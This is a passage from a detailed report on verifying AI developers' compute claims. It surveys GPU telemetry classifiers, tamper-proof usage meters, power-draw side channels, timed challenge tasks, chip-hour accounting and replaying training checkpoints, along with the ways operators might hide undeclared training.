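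They also argue that the energy needed for training helps the verifier. Because training includes a backward pass, it takes about three times as much energy as inference on the same number of tokens. An operator can spread this energy use over a longer period but can't avoid it. But the readings don't include the number of tokens, so a verifier who sees only the energy can't tell whether the chip trained on some text or ran inference on three times as much. The verifier then has to rely on the pattern of energy use over time.

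### What the false alarms would mean

The false-positive rate of 3.06% applies to every chip in every 30-second window. Among 10,000 chips that aren't training, the classifier would wrongly flag about 306 per window, which adds up to about 880,000 wrong flags over the 2,880 windows in a day.

Acting only on repeated flags would remove many false alarms, but fewer than multiplying the false-alarm rates for each window suggests, because a job that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next.

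Suppose another 100 chips in the same building were secretly training. The classifier would flag about 99 of them in each window, alongside the 306 false alarms. Only about a quarter of the flags would be correct, so most follow-up inspections would be wasted. Rahman and Tajdari note that the threshold is adjustable. A regulator looking for secret training might accept more false alarms to catch more of it, while a cloud provider would probably want fewer.

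The classifier is much more reliable for checking a facility's overall split between training and inference than for judging single chips. If an operator with 20,000 chips truthfully reports that 20% are training, the classifier should flag about 4,450 chips per window. If all 20,000 are openly training, it should flag about 19,800. Even if the operator disguised the 16,000 chips it hadn't declared as training and the classifier caught only 43% of them, it would flag about 10,800 in total. That is more than twice the number expected from the operator's report, so a verifier could reject the report without being sure about any particular chip.

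This comparison needs a reliable false-alarm rate for the facility being checked. Rahman and Tajdari's tests didn't include inference for many users at once, which is the constant workload of a data centre serving a popular chatbot. A verifier would have to measure the rate at such a data centre before drawing conclusions from the number of flags.

### More detail at a much higher cost

Engineers use a profiler to examine each small program a GPU runs, including how much arithmetic it does and how much data it moves. This gives far more information than the nine standard readings. *Wave* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) uses Nvidia's profiler to check claims about the size of a model during inference. The method takes measurements from the chip and looks for a model size that would explain them. A claim that the model has at least a certain size fails if only smaller sizes fit the measurements.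 Xu, Gong and colleagues tested the method on two consumer GPUs and the H100, according to the project's code page, sept-usc's *Wave*.

Rahman and Tajdari put Wave's accuracy at 87 to 93%, below their own 98.2%. The two figures measure different things, since Wave examines inference models and Rahman and Tajdari's method separates training from everything else. Wave is also useful for a compute report in a different way, because its task involves the number of parameters, which is the P in the model formula.

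Rahman and Tajdari report that Wave's profiling adds 1,200 to 5,300% to the running time, so a job takes 13 to 54 times as long. At the lower figure, a 100-day training run would last more than three and a half years. Profiling would be practical only for spot checks. If a verifier profiled one step in a thousand, the job would take about 1 to 5% longer, but the evidence would cover only those steps.

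### Why a verifier can't yet rely on the readings

Rahman and Tajdari's results depend on the readings being genuine. A cloud provider checking its customers can reasonably assume they are, so it could use the classifier today. The assumption fails when an operator owns its machines and controls all the software on them.

Monfared and colleagues find that current GPUs, including the H100, keep no sealed log (a record the owner can't change afterwards) of their use. Software with full control of the server can reset the chip's counters, replace their values or stop them from being reported. O'Gara and colleagues also note that users can reset performance counters directly, which is convenient for engineers timing a program.

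Attestation doesn't cover a chip's activity readings. Confidential computing protects a job from interference, but Monfared and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee an account of the resources the job used.

Rahman and Tajdari say that verification needs genuine readings, a protected channel to the verifier, and attestation of the monitoring program itself. Without that attestation, an operator could substitute a classifier that labels everything as inference.

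### What a trustworthy usage record needs

The record needs a counter that can only rise, which O'Gara and colleagues call a monotonic counter. It must keep its value when the chip loses power. If the operator can't lower the counter, a verifier can subtract an old reading from a new one to find how much work the chip did in between, even if the verifier received nothing during that time.

A chip's running count of its operations is hard to store. An H100 at its peak rate would fill a 64-bit counter of single operations in about five hours, so the counter has to be wider or count in larger units. Flash memory, which keeps data without power, is too slow to record each operation and wears out if the chip rewrites it too often. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count about once an hour, with a small backup power supply to save it again if the power fails. A simpler chip could add a fixed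 amount to its count at every restart. The count would then be slightly too high after an honest restart, but the operator would gain nothing by cutting the power.

Designers must also choose what the counter measures. Petrie, whose chip-licensing design O'Gara and colleagues discuss, favours clock cycles because they are easy to track and hard to tamper with. But cycles keep passing while the arithmetic units are idle, so a cycle count gives only an upper limit on the work the chip could have done. That suits a licence that limits use, but for checking a reported training total it would be better to count uses of the arithmetic units, separately for each number format. O'Gara and colleagues suggest recording several quantities together, since a false value in one might then conflict with the others.

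The chip must sign the record with a private key that never leaves the chip. Ideally, a small security module inside the chip creates the key pair, and the verifier receives the public key before any measurements begin. As in attestation, the signature should also cover a nonce from the verifier.

A total alone doesn't show when the chip did the work, so the verifier also needs a reliable clock. For a connected chip, the verifier can partly rely on its own clock. If it asks for a signed reading on 1 March and another on 9 June, the difference between them is the work done in those 100 days. For a chip that is offline for long periods, O'Gara and colleagues propose a protected clock that keeps running without outside power and corrects for temperature changes.

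Gaps in the record also need to be visible. If entries are numbered, a verifier that receives entries 39 and 61 knows that 21 are missing. It can then compare the chip's running FLOP count in those two entries. If the count hasn't changed, the chip was idle in between, but if it has gone up by 10²⁰ FLOP, the operator needs to explain what the chip was doing.

The whole path from the arithmetic units to the verifier needs protection, because a signature on a false reading is still valid. O'Gara and colleagues stress that security modules can process their input correctly and still give a misleading result if someone has altered that input.

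Even a record that met all these conditions would contain only the operations the chip executed. It would include recomputation, which some reporting rules leave out, and would combine training and inference unless it separated them by job.

### Designs for a usage meter

The cheapest design would use firmware to produce a signed record from the chip's existing counters. These already measure much of what is needed, and attestation could confirm that the chip had loaded the metering firmware. A firmware update might also add metering to chips already in use, although it isn't clear that they have suitable protected storage for the count. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* considers this the weakest design against a determined operator, because the counters are accessible to other software and were built for debugging.

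An attested monitoring program could also run inside a TEE. It would read the counters, perhaps run a classifier on them, and release only a signed result such as "training, 40,000 chip-hours". This could keep the detailed readings private while letting the verifier check which program produced the result. However, Nvidia switches off the performance counters in its current confidential mode, so a program protected by that mode would lack its most important data. It would also be exposed to the physical attacks that have already broken CPU TEEs.

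O'Gara and colleagues are unsure whether a trusted execution environment is necessary. A protected meter and a simple signing module might be enough to count operations, and would give attackers fewer places to look for flaws. Recognising the type of work probably requires more. The performance counters might be enough, or the check might have to read the chip's memory, which would put the operator's secrets at greater risk.

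The most ambitious design is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, which uses the secure enclosure and second processor mentioned earlier. This "guarantee processor" monitors all instructions and data passing between the chip and the outside world. It could count operations without double-counting, and could also support negative claims, such as that a chip did no other work during a declared run. The designers recommend open-source security components so that outsiders can examine how it works, which Nvidia's closed firmware doesn't allow.

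Putting everything in one protected processor makes the system easier to defend, but a single successful attack would defeat it. The processor also has to keep up with one of the fastest chips in the world, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* found no published estimate of how much the processor would slow that chip down.

Petrie has instead proposed spreading thousands of small security blocks across the chip. Each block has an allowance that shrinks as the chip works, and the chip stops functioning properly when the allowance runs out. Each block would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about half a percent of an H100. The body issuing the allowances would know the most work each chip could have done. However, this is a heavy-handed way to check a report, because it also lets that body shut the chip down.

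*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* suggests using the adapted counters for domestic rules, where providers are likely to cooperate, and the enclosed processor for international agreements. This division makes sense because a country that expects its rivals to cheat won't accept a count that the machine's owner might have altered.

### Counting the chips that work together

Even a perfect meter on every declared chip would miss undeclared chips. Connections between chips could reveal some of these, because large-scale training depends on fast links. If each chip checked the identity of every chip it exchanged data with and signed a list of them, a verifier could compare the lists with the operator's inventory. The operator would then need to explain any chip that was on a list but not in the inventory.

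Cluster management software already gives operators much of this information, but O'Gara and colleagues doubt that it is secure enough for a regulator. No single part of the cluster provides enough information on its own, because a server's CPU can monitor only its local connections and a network switch only the devices attached to it. Large clusters also contain equipment from several makers, so the verifier would have to combine many partial records in different formats.

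O'Gara and colleagues propose encrypting all the traffic that leaves a chip. Two chips could then communicate only if both had the right keys, and whoever issued the keys would know how many chips could work together. Blackwell already has the hardware to encrypt traffic between GPUs, though Nvidia built it to protect customers' data. The system would also have to let technicians replace broken chips without treating each replacement as unauthorized.

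An operator could also divide one training run among clusters that look separate. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a few compromised devices might be enough to connect the clusters, which would cost far less than tampering with every chip. Training methods that need less communication are also improving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. Those models are still much smaller than the leading ones, but this means a signed list of neighbours may not always show the full size of a run.

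### How long it would take

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates counting operations on the chip as "requires R&D", its term for ideas that are technically plausible but have no working prototype. It gives the same rating to the guarantee processor and to TEEs that could withstand a determined operator. It rates recognising training from telemetry higher, as usable now where operators cooperate and achievable without fundamental research where they don't. Rahman and Tajdari's results support the rating for cooperative operators, but are weaker evidence for the rating for uncooperative ones until the readings themselves are secure.

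The review relies on an estimate by Aarne and colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop on-chip mechanisms, which would take another four years to become widespread. If the firms had started when the review appeared in April 2026, the first metered chips would be ready between late 2027 and spring 2030, with widespread use starting between late 2031 and spring 2034.

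O'Gara and colleagues also expect significant changes to chip design to take several years. They prefer methods that would work on existing chips, since every month of sales adds more chips without meters. They assume an AI chip stays in use for about three years, so most of today's chips could be retired before a new design became common. But chips sold just before the change would stay in use for years afterward, and a verifier would need another way to check them.

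## Measuring a chip's work without trusting the chip

Sealed usage meters are years away, and readings from today's chips pass through software that the operator controls. A verifier could instead put its own sensors outside the chip. Every operation uses electricity, so a meter on a power cable registers the chip's activity whatever software the operator runs. The operator can't edit the readings without physically interfering with the meter. A verifier could also add these sensors to existing data centres.

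The verifier needs to get inside the building, because power use is much less distinctive when measured from outside. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to verify AI agreements, estimates that a facility with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW) continuously. A power company would notice a load of that size but couldn't tell from the size alone that it came from AI chips. An operator that generates its own electricity might not appear in the power company's records.

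*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, includes power, heat and network measurements among its checks on declared chips. It uses perimeter monitoring for clues and relies on tamper-proof cameras, on-chip mechanisms and inspectors for stronger assurance.

Electrical measurements taken inside the building can help check a compute report's claims about what kind of work the chips did and how much. So far, they are much better for identifying the kind of work than for measuring the amount.

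### Recognising training from a chip's current

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) measured the current flowing into one H200, a later Hopper chip than the H100. They used a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and picks up the magnetic field of the changing current inside it. The equipment took about 10 million readings a second for five seconds at a time.

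The researchers made 930 recordings of undisguised work, covering 17 language models with 4 billion to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three forms of training. They also recorded the chip while it was idle and while it ran 24 tasks unrelated to AI, such as sorting numbers and copying memory.

One random forest first classified each recording as AI work or not, and a second then classified the AI work as training or inference. Together they were right 97% of the time on models left out of their training data. Labeling every recording as training would have been right only 55% of the time.

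Training stands out mainly because of the optimiser update, the step in which the chip adjusts the model's parameters. Inference has no such step. The current drops briefly during the update, probably because memory speed limits it more than arithmetic does. Most of the useful signal changes slowly enough for cheaper equipment to capture. When Gargiulo and Kulp reduced the sampling rate to about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy was still nearly 95%.

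However, the inference recordings covered only models reading text. A chatbot also generates text, which puts a different load on the chip. A verifier would need to test the classifier on both tasks before using it in a data centre that serves customers.

Gargiulo and Kulp then made 680 recordings of training disguised in four ways. They tested each disguise with a classifier trained on the other three but not on that one. It caught at least 99% of the recordings for three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88% for the fourth, in which the update took up about 1% of the recording. Adding a rule based on the update's brief drop in current raised this to at least 98%. They designed the rule with that disguise in mind, so it might do worse against one they hadn't thought of.

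The disguises also reduced training speed by 28 to 69%, so a run that would normally take 100 days would take between 139 and 326 days. This would deter a company racing its competitors, but perhaps not a government with spare chips and no deadline.

### Comparing the current with declared work

A classifier has to recognise training in whatever form the operator gives it. Scher and Thiergart describe an alternative called a signature check. The operator first declares every job that a chip will run. The verifier records measurements of the chip doing those jobs, later compares new measurements with the recorded ones, and investigates any that don't match.

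*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a signature check on a single H200 using sensors outside the chip, and reports finding no earlier test of this kind. The test used 23.4 hours of supply-current recordings and a language model with 168 million parameters, less than a twentieth the size of the model in the European Commission's example. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle.

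The check divides the recording into five-second windows and describes each one with 25 features, such as how the signal's strength is spread across frequencies. An isolation forest, a program that finds unusual data, is trained on windows of declared work. It repeatedly splits the data at random and gives a high score to any window separated from the others after only a few splits, since that window is unlike the rest.

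The verifier also needs a threshold for deciding which scores are suspicious. Kimpson took separate recordings of declared work and set the threshold at the score that 5% of their windows exceeded. The reference consists of these recordings and the ones used to fit the program.

With a complete reference and no prior examples of training, the check flagged at least 99.9% of the windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. But Kimpson had used these recordings while developing the method, so they are a weaker test than the recordings Kimpson set aside from a later day.

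On that day, the check ran continuously and raised an alarm when it flagged three of five consecutive windows. Kimpson had hidden 192 episodes of training, lasting from 5 seconds to 4 minutes, within declared inference. The recording cut four short, and the check found all of the other 188. When an episode set off a new alarm, the median delay was three seconds. For 47 episodes, an alarm was already on when training began, probably because of the previous episode.

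The check raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for 8.35 of those hours and spent only about 28 minutes on inference. There were no false alarms during inference, though with so little data the true rate there could still be as high as six an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would produce about 2,270 an hour across 20,000 chips. A verifier would have to show that the rate is far lower before inspectors could follow up every alarm.

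An alarm also doesn't mean that the chip was training. The alarm was on for 99.8% of the time the chip spent on non-AI work, which was correct because nobody had declared that work. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in a nuclear inspection, which prompts questions and may have an innocent explanation.

### When the reference is wrong

The operator controls the chip while the verifier records the reference, so the reference can be wrong either because someone forgot to include a job or because the operator secretly ran something else. Kimpson distinguishes loud failures, which cause alarms during declared work, from silent ones, which let hidden training pass without an alarm.

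In one test, the reference contained only text generation, so the check was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. The monitor is useless in that state, but the verifier can infer from the constant alarms that something is wrong with the reference.

Kimpson then added idle recordings to the reference data used to set the threshold, but not to the data used to fit the program. The program still gave the idle chip high scores, which pushed the threshold above the scores for training. The check therefore missed all 188 hidden episodes. It also raised no alarms on declared work, so a verifier could not have told it apart from the working version.

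Training in the reference recordings can have the same effect. Adding 18 windows of training (a minute and a half) to the 340 windows that set the threshold made the check miss one of the hidden runs completely. The verifier therefore needs to supervise the recordings closely enough to know that the chip is doing only the declared work.

A verifier can check for silent failures by running its own training job and seeing whether the monitor flags it. The working monitor flagged every window of such a job, while the one with the misplaced idle recordings flagged only 0.17%, so one test job would have exposed that fault. But the test can miss other faults. When Kimpson added the 18 windows of training, the monitor still flagged more than 99% of ordinary training but missed the hidden run. Test jobs should therefore resemble the declared work as closely as hidden training might.

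References also go out of date. One that Kimpson built from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of text generation recorded on other days. The main reference, which covered several sessions, was much more stable. A real data centre might serve dozens of models, and the verifier would have to record all of them and update the reference whenever the operator added another. Kimpson didn't test how this workload would grow.

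Classifiers can also mislabel declared work that wasn't in the recordings used to build them. Kimpson built a classifier using Gargiulo and Kulp's method and recordings, including the disguised ones, and tested it on the new data. It labelled all the declared prompt reading as training. A version built only from their undisguised recordings made that mistake 2.4% of the time but missed one hidden run entirely. The two studies measured current differently, which may explain some of the errors, but a regulator's equipment would also vary between sites.

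### Using one meter for a whole building

Putting a separate sensor on each of 20,000 chips would mean installing and protecting a lot of equipment. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, propose monitoring the power supply of the whole facility.

In most large training runs, the chips stop calculating about once a second to exchange results, and their power draw falls by about 30% each time. Power draw is less regular during inference for many users because requests arrive and finish at different times.

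The method measures the strength of different rhythms in overlapping 16-second pieces of the power record, then searches for a rhythm that persists from piece to piece. It allows the rhythm to drift slowly, as happens in real training when an overheated chip slows the rest, but penalizes sudden jumps.

In simulations, the method detected at least 96% of undisguised training runs from five minutes of data, with a false-alarm rate of 1%. The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%.

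A false-alarm rate of 1% per five-minute window would produce about three false alarms a day. The researchers therefore combined the results from a whole day, which reduced the rate to about 0.1% per day. Only one of the eight disguises they tried hid most of the five-minute windows. Its strongest form hid 73% of them, but the combined test still caught 87% of the disguised runs within a day.

This disguise makes training less efficient. In an experiment with a 30-million-parameter model, the operator needed 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held for large models, an operator using the disguise would have to hide nearly twice as much compute.

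All the facility data were simulated, and the researchers had no measured traces to check their model of inference against. Some innocent work also has a regular rhythm, such as processing a large batch of documents overnight. Batteries could smooth the power draw, and a data centre might install them anyway to protect the electricity grid. The verifier would then need a meter between the batteries and the chips.

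A meter on the whole building also works best when the operator has declared no training at all. If the operator may run some training, finding a training rhythm doesn't show which run produced it or how large that run is.

### Why one energy reading fits many totals

To estimate the amount of work, the verifier can add up all the energy that the chips use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, start from a simple equation:

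E = r × C + E₀

E is the total energy, C the number of operations the chips execute, and r the average energy per operation. E₀ is the overhead, which includes the energy chips use even when they aren't calculating. If the verifier knew r and E₀, it could calculate C by subtracting E₀ from E and dividing by r.

But r isn't fixed. An operation uses energy to switch transistors on and off, and the amount depends on how many switch and on the square of the voltage. Kimpson and colleagues measured three sources of variation in r on an Nvidia A100, the H100's predecessor, and estimated a fourth.

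| What varies | Highest energy per operation divided by lowest |
|---|---|
| Number format, from 32-bit fractions to 8-bit integers | 13.5 |
| The values of the numbers | 1.9 |
| How far the data travels within the chip | 1.04 |
| Voltage | About 1.5 (estimated) |

The values matter because multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors. The effect of distance was small in this test but would probably be larger for work that moves a lot of data.

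Across the formats and values tested, energy per operation ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule). One kilowatt-hour could power about 1.8 × 10¹⁷ of the most energy-intensive operations or 4.6 × 10¹⁸ of the least energy-intensive, so even a perfectly accurate energy meter would leave the verifier with a 25-fold range of possible operation counts.

### The hidden work that energy can't exclude

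The range narrows if the verifier can confirm that the declared work ran and which number format it used. For 16-bit work, the A100 used between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules per operation. The verifier still has to accept any energy total an honest operator could have produced, including one near the top of that range. If the declared work used less energy than that, the difference could have powered hidden work.

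The overhead leaves room for hidden work in the same way. Together, the two differences set an upper limit:

C_hidden ≤ [(r_max − r_min) × C_declared + (E₀_max − E₀_min)] / r_hidden

The first part of the numerator is the uncertainty about the energy used by the declared work, and the second is the uncertainty about the overhead. Dividing this spare energy by r_hidden, the lowest energy a hidden operation could need, converts it into a number of operations.

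Kimpson and colleagues express the result as β, the largest amount of hidden work that the verifier can't exclude, divided by the chips' capacity in the declared number format. In terms of utilisation, U, the energy limit becomes:

β ≤ U × (r_max − r_min) / r_hidden + (E₀_max − E₀_min) / (r_hidden × capacity)

The hidden work also has to fit into the time that the declared work leaves free:

β ≤ (1 − U) × γ

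Here γ is the peak rate for the hidden work's number format divided by the peak rate for the declared format. It is 2 if the declared work uses 16-bit numbers and the hidden work uses 8-bit ones. β cannot exceed the lower of the two limits.

As declared work increases, the energy limit rises because there is more uncertainty about energy, and the time limit falls because less time is left for anything else. The worst case for the verifier is where the two limits are equal, at a utilisation of 42%, close to the 40% in the earlier 20,000-chip example. Uncertainty about the declared work then adds about 0.90 to the energy limit and uncertainty about the overhead adds about 0.26, for a total of 1.16. The time limit is also 1.16 (0.58 × 2).

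A β of 1.16 means the verifier can't rule out hidden work equal to 116% of everything the chips could have done in the declared format. The hidden work can exceed 100% because it uses a faster format. For the 20,000-chip cluster, 116% would be about 2.0 × 10²⁶ operations. That figure is only an illustration, since the measurements come from single A100s and Kimpson and colleagues haven't extended the limit to a whole facility.

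The 1.16 also includes 8-bit integer operations, which aren't strictly FLOP (although California's threshold covers both). The researchers think it unlikely that anyone would train a leading model entirely in that format. If the hidden work used 16-bit numbers like the declared work, β would be 0.66, or about 1.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP for the cluster, which still exceeds the 10²⁶ threshold. Energy measurements alone therefore couldn't rule out a second, undeclared run in the building large enough to cross it.

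The 1.16 figure may be too pessimistic because it assumes that every uncertain quantity favours the cheater at once. To test how much an operator could hide, the researchers compared honest and dishonest runs that used the same total energy on another A100. The hidden work reached 0.41 of capacity, at a declared utilisation of about 22%. For the 20,000-chip cluster, this would be about 7.0 × 10²⁵ operations in 8-bit integers. If a verifier has only energy readings and a confirmed number format, the true worst case lies between 0.41 and 1.16 of capacity.

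### What it takes to reduce the uncertainty

Kimpson and colleagues calculated how far other evidence and assumptions could reduce β. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it.

| What the verifier adds | β | Hidden operations in the 20,000-chip example |
|---|---|---|
| Confirms that the declared work ran, and its number format | 1.16 | 2.0 × 10²⁶ |
| Re-runs the declared work on its own chips, knowing the clock speed and where the data was stored | 0.34 | 5.8 × 10²⁵ |
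| Assumes that hidden work costs at least as much energy per operation as two realistic AI workloads | 0.071 | 1.2 × 10²⁵ |
| Assumes the overhead of a chip in use, not a cold one | 0.059 | 1.0 × 10²⁵ |

Re-running the work helps because it shows how much energy that calculation needs. But the operator's chips may have run at a different voltage, which depends on the clock speed. The verifier therefore has to know the clock speed, and nobody has a deployable way to observe it independently. Without it, β stays at about 1 even if the verifier re-runs everything. The researchers suggest that a nearby antenna might detect the clock speed from the chips' radio emissions, but they haven't tested this.

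The β of 0.34 also depends on how closely the verifier's chips match the operator's. Measurements on four A100s of the same model agreed to within 2 or 3%. The calculation assumes a gap of 0.05 picojoules per operation, slightly more than those measurements found. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which might apply to chips from different makers, β would be about 0.54.

The third row makes the largest proportional difference, but it assumes that the cheater's hidden operations do useful work. The earlier figures allow for hidden operations on zeros, which use very little energy and compute nothing useful. Kimpson and colleagues therefore measured part of a real language model processing real text and found that it used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as operations on zeros. This is a more realistic figure for hidden AI work, but they tested only two versions,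 and another useful calculation might use less energy.

Even the final β of 0.059 would leave room for about 1.0 × 10²⁵ operations in the 20,000-chip example. That number is close to the EU's main threshold, but it includes 8-bit integer operations, which are not FLOP. Most of what remains comes from uncertainty about the overhead. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly, β would fall to about 0.030.

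The researchers took their energy readings from the A100's own counter, which they could trust because they controlled the machine. An external meter would also include losses in the power supplies and perhaps the electricity used for cooling, which would probably make the overhead more uncertain.

### Giving the chip a timed task

A verifier can also test whether a chip has spare capacity by giving it a task and timing the answer. If the chip is busy with other work, the answer should arrive late. Monfared and colleagues developed four such tasks, which don't depend on the chip's firmware or its own activity readings. Each includes fresh random numbers so that the operator can't compute the answer in advance.

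The first is proof of work, the kind of search puzzle used in cryptocurrency mining. The chip has to find an input whose hash is below a chosen target, which it can do only by trial and error. The verifier can check the answer with a single calculation. Since luck affects how long each search takes, the verifier needs many answers before it can judge how busy the chip is.

The second task is a long chain of calculations in which each step needs the result of the one before. More processors can't speed up a single chain, so the chip works on many chains at once. Completion time varies much less than for the search puzzle, so the verifier needs fewer answers to reach a conclusion.

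The third task combines the search puzzle with large matrix multiplications. It uses the tensor cores, while the sequential task uses the chip's general arithmetic units, so a late answer to the third task is better evidence of competing AI work.

The fourth checks memory. The verifier fills a large part of the chip's memory with random data and, at unpredictable times, asks for a hash that depends on it. In a test on an H100 with 60 gigabytes of data, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer if the data was in the server's ordinary memory. A late answer suggests that something else took up the space. When the researchers ran a model with 72 billion parameters alongside the test, the model forced some of the data out and caused a visible delay.

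| Task | What a late answer suggests | Power and time | Other costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle | Other work is using the processor or memory | Continuous high power, many answers needed | Slows other work and takes some memory |
| Sequential calculation | Other work is using the general arithmetic units | Continuous power, fewer answers needed | Slows other work and takes some memory |
| Matrix puzzle | Other work is using the tensor cores | Continuous high power, many answers needed | Takes some memory and competes for the tensor cores |
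| Memory check | Other work has displaced the test data | Very little extra power, one answer may be enough | Ties up a large part of the memory |

These tasks are most useful for chips that the operator says are idle. On a chip that is already doing declared work, a delay could come from that work or from something hidden, so the verifier would need to know how much delay to expect. But keeping idle chips busy wastes energy. At about one kilowatt per chip, testing 5,000 idle H100s continuously for 100 days could use up to 12 million kilowatt-hours. The memory check avoids most of that energy use because the chip does almost nothing between questions.

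The operator could also run the task on a different chip. Monfared and colleagues make this harder by choosing tasks that suit GPUs and by using small rounding differences to identify the model of GPU. These differences can't distinguish two chips of the same model, so an undeclared H100 could do the task in place of a declared one. The operator wouldn't gain any capacity while the undeclared H100 was busy with the task, but the verifier wouldn't learn that the operator had an extra chip.

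The experiments tested the tasks with language models running inference on an H100 and an older Nvidia T4. Larger models generally caused longer delays, as expected. The researchers didn't report results for training. They also left choosing pass marks and measuring error rates to later work, so a verifier couldn't yet say how late an answer must be to justify suspecting hidden work.

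## Accounting for every chip and every hour

Even if every check described so far worked perfectly, the verifier couldn't conclude that the operator's report was complete. The 20,000 declared H100s could all pass attestation, reply on time from the declared site and keep signed counts of their operations, but the operator might have another 5,000 H100s in a building it hasn't mentioned. At 40% utilisation over the same 100 days, those chips would perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is a quarter of the declared run, but well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP.

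Compute accounting is a way to look for such gaps. The verifier lists the operator's chips, works out how much computing they could have done, subtracts the declared work it has checked, and asks whether the remainder is enough for an undeclared run. A verifier could try to account for electricity, data or researchers instead. Baker and colleagues prefer chips because chips have fewer uses outside AI than electricity does and are harder to hide than data.

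### Working out the remainder

Chip-hours, which cloud companies also use for billing, are a more useful unit for these accounts than operations. The declared run used 40% of the operations the 20,000 chips could have performed, so counting operations would leave a remainder of 60% of capacity, or about 1.0 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Most of that was never available for other work, because the chips were waiting for data or for each other.

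If the verifier learns about the extra 5,000 chips, the accounts look like this:

| Entry | Chip-hours |
|---|---|
| 25,000 chips for 100 days | 60 million |
| Declared training run | 48 million |
| Remainder | 12 million |

The operator might reply that the 5,000 chips spent 7.2 million of those hours answering customers' questions. If the verifier confirms this, 4.8 million hours are left. In that time, the chips could perform 6.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP at 40% utilisation, which is below the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but at 60% they could slightly exceed it. To rule out a separate run above the threshold, even at 60% utilisation, the verifier would have to account for about 92% of all the chip-hours.

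A threshold of 10²⁶ is much easier to check. Even at the chips' peak rate, all 12 million hours would be too few for a run of that size. If the operator had used those hours to train the declared model further at 40% utilisation, the model's total would have risen from 6.8 × 10²⁵ to 8.5 × 10²⁵, still below the threshold.

The entry for the declared run also needs checking. Even if the verifier confirms that the run took 6.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the chips may not have needed all 48 million hours to do it. Baker and colleagues describe three ways to deal with this. The first assumes that the operator worked efficiently:

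chip-hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × best realistic utilisation)

The run accounts for all 48 million hours if the best realistic utilisation is 40%, but only 38.4 million if it is 50%. The chips could have done another 1.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in the remaining 9.6 million hours, so a dispute over ten percentage points of utilisation can involve as much compute as the 5,000 missing chips could have supplied.

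Training commonly reaches about 50% utilization, but the achievable figure varies with the model, hardware and software, so an honest operator with inefficient software would seem to be hiding something. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such operators improve their software, but acknowledge that between rival countries this would mean giving away technology.

The second method estimates the operations the chips executed from measurements such as power draw. It must allow for recomputation and for variation in the energy each operation uses, which in the earlier example was wide enough to leave room for a second large run. The third method counts an hour as accounted for only if the chip's power draw or data traffic matches a declared job that the verifier has checked. The signature check on a single H200 was an early test of part of this idea. It is still unclear whether an operator could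 fit a job into fewer hours without changing its physical pattern.

### Repeating part of a run

The verifier should subtract declared work only if it really happened. Otherwise an operator could hide training by declaring invented jobs. The verifier can check by repeating a random sample of the work and comparing the results.

For a training run, the operator has to save checkpoints (snapshots of the model's parameters) at regular intervals. It also has to keep the code, the data, the order in which the data was used, the random seeds (the starting values for any random choices) and the internal state of the optimiser. The verifier picks a checkpoint at random, runs the declared code on the declared data from that point, and compares the result with the next saved checkpoint. To check inference, the verifier repeats a random sample of requests.

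Suppose the operator divides the 100-day run into 1,000 segments of 2.4 hours each. If it invented 10% of them, a random sample of 30 would include at least one invented segment about 96% of the time. Repeating the 30 sampled segments takes 3% of the original compute, or about 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The whole cluster could do this in three days, or 600 chips could do it in 100 days at the same utilisation.

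Baker and colleagues would do this on a small "trusted cluster". The verifier would supply and run the chips, and the operator would control what information leaves the room. Scher and Thiergart call equipment that both sides trust "a tall order".

A match shows that the declared code and data lead from one checkpoint to the next, but it doesn't prove that the operator originally produced the checkpoints that way. An operator might join records from different runs and present them as a single run. Only the segment containing the join would fail to match, and a sample of 30 segments out of 1,000 would include it 3% of the time.

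Baker and colleagues therefore recommend checking every segment with tests that need less compute. These tests, from Choi and colleagues, look for sudden jumps in the parameters and check whether each checkpoint shows signs of memorising the data it has just seen. The verifier can also require random starting parameters and a random data order, which make records harder to forge. A random order isn't possible when the model generates its own training data as it trains, as in some reinforcement learning. Researchers have tested these defences in only a few experiments, and nobody has proved that they would stop a new kind of forgery.

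An operator can also pad real work by declaring the same job twice, or by declaring calculations that had no effect on the result. A verifier can search for duplicates and use software to look for unnecessary code. Baker and colleagues think unnecessary calculations would be the hardest to detect.

### Why an honest repeat may not match

Computers round numbers, so the order of a calculation can change its result. Suppose a chip keeps seven significant digits. If it adds 1 to 100 million, the result rounds back to 100 million, and subtracting 100 million leaves 0. If it subtracts first and then adds 1, the answer is 1.

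GPUs often add numbers in whatever order the partial results arrive, because this is faster than waiting for a fixed order. Repeating an honestly reported run on the same chips can therefore produce slightly different parameters. In training, each step starts from the result of the last, so the differences can grow during a segment. Using a different type of chip may add more.

The verifier has to set a limit on the differences it accepts that is loose enough for honest work to pass but strict enough to catch false records. Shorter segments give differences less time to grow, but the operator then has to save more checkpoints. According to Baker and colleagues, the random differences in some of Choi and colleagues' training experiments were small compared with the signs of cheating. A verifier would still need to measure the differences on clusters of thousands of chips before setting a limit.

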